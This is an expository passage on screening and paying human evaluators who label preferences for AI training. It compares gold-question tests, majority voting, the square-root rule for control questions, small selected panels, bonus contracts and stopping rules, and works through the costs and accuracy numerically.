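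The argument is weaker where specialists themselves disagree about what is safe, as they do about how to reply to people in distress. A crisis line could reasonably choose evaluators whose approach fits its work, as Jafari and colleagues suggest, and disclose that it has done so. For a general chatbot, whose users could be anyone, Jafari and colleagues suggest treating strong disagreement between experts as a signal for more cautious behaviour or human review.

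The case for keeping dissenters is easiest to make when they differ in taste. Somebody who likes short answers isn't making a mistake, and a model can give short answers to people who want them and long ones to everybody else. Removing evaluators with unusual tastes only makes the model worse for users who share those tastes, so a developer should screen only for attention.

The objection to excluding evaluators for low agreement is strongest in politics, because an evaluator's agreement score depends on whom else the developer hired. The same careful conservative would pass in a mostly conservative pool and fail in a mostly liberal one. The developer still needs a policy for political questions, but it can govern the model's conduct instead of its opinions. If the policy is to describe each side's position in terms its supporters would accept, evaluators of any political persuasion can apply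 it, and the developer can test whether they recognise a fair account of a view they reject.

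## What screening costs and when it pays

Checking evaluators can cost a developer more than it is worth, even when they all want the same things from a model. The main alternative is to accept everyone and buy several labels for each comparison, so that careful evaluators outvote careless ones.

### What a developer pays for

The most obvious cost is collecting test answers, including those from candidates who fail and never label anything. Somebody also has to write the questions. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) reports that platforms usually hire experts to write gold questions by hand, which it describes as expensive, slow and error-prone.

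*SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, shows some of the upkeep that screening requires. Its researchers used CrowdFlower, which mixed in test questions with known answers and required workers to get at least 70% of them right. The researchers rewrote or removed the few test questions that workers kept failing, then added questions on which all three annotators had agreed. This is an easy way to get more test questions, but any mistake that the three shared becomes part of the answer key.

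CrowdFlower never showed a worker the same gold question twice, so the supply of gold questions limited how much each person could do. If there are 50 gold questions and one in every ten questions is gold, a worker has to stop after 500 questions. Safety axioms remove the need to write gold questions, but only for the few outputs they cover. Testing also delays the first usable labels.

### One label from a tested evaluator or three from anybody

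If 70% of the people in a pool are right 80% of the time and the other 30% guess, a label from a random member is right 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of the time. If three random members judge each comparison and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79.6% of the time.

Now suppose the developer gives each candidate 20 gold questions and hires those who get at least 14 right. A candidate from the 80% group passes 91% of the time, and a guesser passes 6% of the time. Of 100 candidates, about 66 pass, including about two guessers. A single label from the people hired is right 79.2% of the time, about the same as the majority of three labels.

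The 100 candidates give 2,000 test answers, or about 30 per person hired. If each person hired labels n comparisons, screening requires n + 30 answers per hire, while collecting three labels per comparison requires 3n. Screening therefore requires fewer answers once each person labels more than about 15 comparisons.

This leaves out the cost of the gold questions. If each question costs as much as 50 ordinary labels, 20 questions cost as much as 1,000 labels. A developer who hires 100 people needs about 20 labels from each to break even, and one who hires ten needs about 65 from each.

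Both methods can be made cheaper. The developer could buy a third label only when the first two disagree, which gives the same majority for an average of 2.4 labels. A test could end once a candidate has 14 right answers or 7 wrong ones, which cuts its average length to 16 questions. With both savings, and again ignoring the gold questions, the break-even point is about 17 labels.

The table shows what happens when other assumptions change, using the original 20-question test.

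| Pool and method | Accuracy with screening | Random labels needed to match it | Break-even, in labels per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% guess, one screened label | 79.2% | 3 | 15 |
| 30% guess, majority of three screened labels | 88.8% | 7 | 23 |
| 60% guess, one screened label | 77.4% | 9 | 6 |
| 30% guess, the others share all their errors, one screened label | 79.3% | 7 | 5 |

In the last row, the careful evaluators all make the same mistake on the same fifth of the items. Extra labels remove only the noise from the guessers, so screening has a larger advantage. But neither method can exceed about 80%, however much the developer spends. A higher pass mark would help only if some evaluators avoid the shared mistake and the test includes items that reveal it.

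Screening helps much less when few evaluators guess. If 10% of the pool guess, a randomly chosen label is right 77% of the time without screening and 79.8% with it. Taking the majority of three randomly chosen labels from the unscreened pool does better, at 86.6%, because it also corrects careful evaluators' occasional mistakes.

### More labels or more comparisons

A developer training a reward model doesn't need every comparison to have the right label. The developer could buy one label for each of three comparisons instead of three labels for one.

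Chowdhury and colleagues' result for randomly flipped labels gives a rough idea of which is better. If the amount of training data needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the error rate, each label is worth (1 − 2f)². A label that is right 71% of the time is worth 0.42² = 0.18, and a majority that is right 79.6% of the time is worth 0.35. The majority is therefore worth about two single labels but costs three. Unless new comparisons are scarce or expensive to produce, repeating labels is a poor use of money if the only purpose is to train on them. (Repeats are still necessary for measuring agreement.)

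Measured this way, a screened label is worth 1.9 unscreened ones, so the break-even point in the original pool rises from 15 labels to about 33. In the pool with only 10% guessers, it rises to about 110.

These numbers are small for a professional evaluator, who would pass 110 labels within a day at a rate of 1,000 a week. But on a crowdsourcing site where most people leave after a dozen tasks, an entrance test could easily cost more than it saves.

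### The square-root rule

If an evaluator has time for 100 questions, each gold question used to check their work leaves one fewer for the comparisons the developer wants judged. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) worked out the best split between the two kinds of question for workers who estimate quantities such as prices. As a rule of thumb, the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the total, so 10 out of 100 or 32 out of 1,000.

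In their simplest model, each worker's estimate is the true value plus a personal bias and some noise. The developer estimates the bias from k control questions, subtracts it from the worker's other answers, and averages the results over the r workers who answered each question. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The 1/k comes from the remaining uncertainty about each worker's bias. More control questions reduce that uncertainty, but they also reduce r, because a worker who answers ℓ questions in total answers only ℓ − k of the other questions. The error is smallest when k is close to √ℓ.

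For ℓ = 100, the exact optimum is 9 control questions. Using one makes the expected error 65% larger, and using 50 makes it 67% larger. Any number from 5 to 20 keeps the expected error within 8% of the minimum, so a developer doesn't need to choose the number precisely.

If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number of control questions rises to about √(3ℓ), or 17 out of 100. The developer needs fewer if they estimate bias from agreement on the ordinary questions as well as from the control questions. With as many workers as items, the number needed is then about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of items. For 100 questions per worker and 10,000 items, that is one control question per worker.

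The saving depends on modeling the workers' errors correctly. In one simulation, the workers had biases, but the joint method modeled them as differing only in noise. The method then needed almost half of all questions to be control questions, and it still did worse than scoring workers on the control questions alone.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also tested the rule on real estimates. When 386 people predicted the results of American football games, the best number of control questions was close to what the rule predicted. When 155 students estimated the prices of household goods, the best number was somewhat higher than predicted, though using too few reduced accuracy only slightly. All the students tended to guess too low, which averaging alone could not have corrected.

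The square-root rule does not apply directly to preference labels. Its simplest version corrects a bias that is the same on every item, and such a bias cancels out when an evaluator compares two answers. The rule is also derived for accurate averages rather than for catching people who guess. To catch guessers, Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because a small set is easier for evaluators to game. For someone who labels 1,000 comparisons, the rule happens to give a number in that range.

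### A few good evaluators or a large crowd

Once a developer has test results, it may be better not to use everybody who passed. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, studied how many workers to choose from a tested pool when all of those chosen label every item. For questions with two possible answers, they score a group S by

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|S|}}\sum_{i \in S}(2w_i-1)^2$$

Here w_i is worker i's accuracy and |S| is the number of workers. A higher F lowers the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate of a weighted vote. Adding a worker increases both the sum and the divisor, so it raises F only if the new worker's (2w − 1)² is more than about half the group's average.

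An evaluator who is right 90% of the time has a score of 0.64 alone. Adding somebody who is right 60% of the time reduces the group's score to (0.64 + 0.04)/√2 = 0.48. (A worker who is always wrong counts for as much as one who is always right, because the vote can reverse their answers.)

The developer knows only test results, and short tests exaggerate differences between workers. Li and Liu therefore subtract a correction for luck. After ten control questions, a worker with eight right answers contributes 0.29 instead of 0.36. A worker with six contributes less than zero and is never chosen.

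One paper simulated 31 workers, each tested on ten control questions, who labelled 1,000 items. The budget allowed from 3 to 31 workers per item. The paper's selection method always chose fewer than ten, yet its results were more accurate than those from using as many of the top-scoring workers as the budget allowed. Testing all 31 workers takes only 310 answers, while using fewer than 10 workers per item instead of 20 saves more than 10,000 labels.

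Results were similar on three real sets of questions, about general knowledge, technical terms and photographs of birds. On the general-knowledge questions, Dawid and Skene's method became more accurate as the budget grew to about ten workers, then less accurate as weaker workers joined.

Extra workers did harm here because ten questions are too few to set good weights, which wouldn't be a problem if the developer knew everyone's accuracy exactly and weighted their votes accordingly. The simulated pool was also very weak, with an average accuracy of about 53%, so many workers were guessing or doing worse than chance. A developer with a better pool or longer tests should expect a smaller advantage from choosing so few workers.

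Another drawback of a small panel in preference training is that its members may have unusual tastes. Six people who do well on clear questions may all like long answers, with nobody left to outvote them. Li and Liu used questions with right answers, so their results don't measure this effect.

### Paying for care instead of excluding people

A developer can also use test results to set pay. *Binary contracts* give evaluators a base wage and a bonus if they pass a check. *Linear contracts* pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse both with a principal–agent model, in which a company wants careful work but cannot see how careful an evaluator is, so it relies on the checks.

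Evaluators who know the bonus rules can adjust how much care they take, so adding checks shows who deserves the bonus more slowly than it would if each person's care were fixed. Suppose the bonus requires 90% consistency on repeated questions, and a careful person is consistent on 99%. Someone who guesses on 13% of items is consistent on about 93%. This person misses the bonus about 12% of the time with 100 checks, but only about once in a thousand times with 1,000 checks. Because the longer test is more accurate, the evaluator can safely work closer to the pass mark. If the company raises the mark, the evaluator again settles just above it, and the decision stays close.

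An uncertain bonus is expensive because most people dislike risk and want higher average pay to accept it. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the company's result with what it could achieve if it saw the evaluator's effort directly. With n checks, the shortfall is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}} \;\text{ for a binary contract}, \qquad \frac{1}{n} \;\text{ for a linear one}$$

Increasing the number of checks from 50 to 200 reduces the shortfall to about 43% of its earlier size under a binary contract, and to 25% under a linear one. No contract can improve on the linear contract's rate of 1/n, where n is the number of checks. These rates leave out constant factors, so they don't show which contract is cheaper for a particular number of checks.

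The result assumes that evaluators can vary their effort continuously. If they could choose only between a few levels, such as careful and careless, a binary contract's shortfall would shrink exponentially. If they didn't mind risk, a linear contract would achieve the ideal outcome with a single check, because only average pay would matter to them.

Repetition checks are far less informative when careful people often fail to match their earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they matched them only 68% of the time. At that rate and an effort level of 90%, the formula in Liu, Wang and colleagues implies that a linear contract needs about 30 times as many checks as it would at a 99% match rate to have the same shortfall.

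This is theory, supported by simulations that assume how people value money and effort. The Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues offered every participant a bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

Other work gives mixed evidence on whether higher pay improves quality. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe early studies in which it did not, and later ones in which it did, on tasks where more effort could improve the result. One study found that pay made little difference to very engaged or very disengaged workers but improved the work of those in between. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' own face-labelling experiment, bonuses alone did not help, but feedback on gold questions worked better when combined with warnings and quality-based bonuses.

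Pay can increase effort, but it can't give somebody medical knowledge, so exclusion remains necessary for people who can't do the task.

### Choosing whom to ask

Jin and colleagues point out that assigning questions to workers at random often costs more than necessary because it ignores what each worker knows. In *active teacher selection*, Freedman and colleagues weigh what an evaluator's answer would reveal against its price.

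If errors are random, then by the measure used above, a label from a specialist who is right 95% of the time is worth 0.81, and a label from an ordinary evaluator who is right 75% of the time is worth 0.25. The specialist is then worth hiring at up to roughly 3.2 times the ordinary price per label.

The value of a label also depends on how close the comparison is. In the Bradley–Terry formula with a multiplier β for each evaluator, the information that one label gives about the score gap Δ is

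$$\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

When two answers differ by only 0.2, a label from a specialist with β = 10 carries about 42 times as much information as one from an ordinary evaluator with β = 1. When they differ by 1, the ordinary evaluator's label carries about 43 times as much as the specialist's. Barnett and colleagues found this advantage of less rational evaluators, which depends on knowing each evaluator's β.

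The formula suggests that close comparisons should go to specialists and that clear ones can go to anybody. Data from a very different setting support this. Abraham and colleagues analysed 250,000 answers by 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal platform, where tasks included judging web pages for a search engine. The best workers were much more accurate than the worst on hard questions, but there was very little difference on easy ones.

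A developer rarely knows in advance which comparisons are close. Abraham and colleagues therefore use a *stopping rule*, which asks one worker at a time and stops when one answer is far enough ahead. Their improved version first treats workers almost equally. If the answers stay divided, the question is probably hard, so the rule gives more weight to workers with good records. In simulations based on the Microsoft data, this version did better than giving each worker a fixed weight.

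They also studied how to choose workers whose quality is not yet known. The system has to spend money trying people out while sending most of the work to those who have done well so far. A method that dropped poor performers early did significantly better than assigning workers uniformly.

When a stopping rule is used for preference labels, most of the money can go to comparisons where extra labels help least. Abraham and colleagues treat the most popular answer as the correct one, so a question counts as hard whenever people are divided. If evaluators are split evenly over whether a reply should be blunt or gentle, a developer following the rule will keep paying for labels without ever reaching a clear majority. Developers should therefore limit the number of labels per comparison and have somebody read the comparisons that reach the limit.
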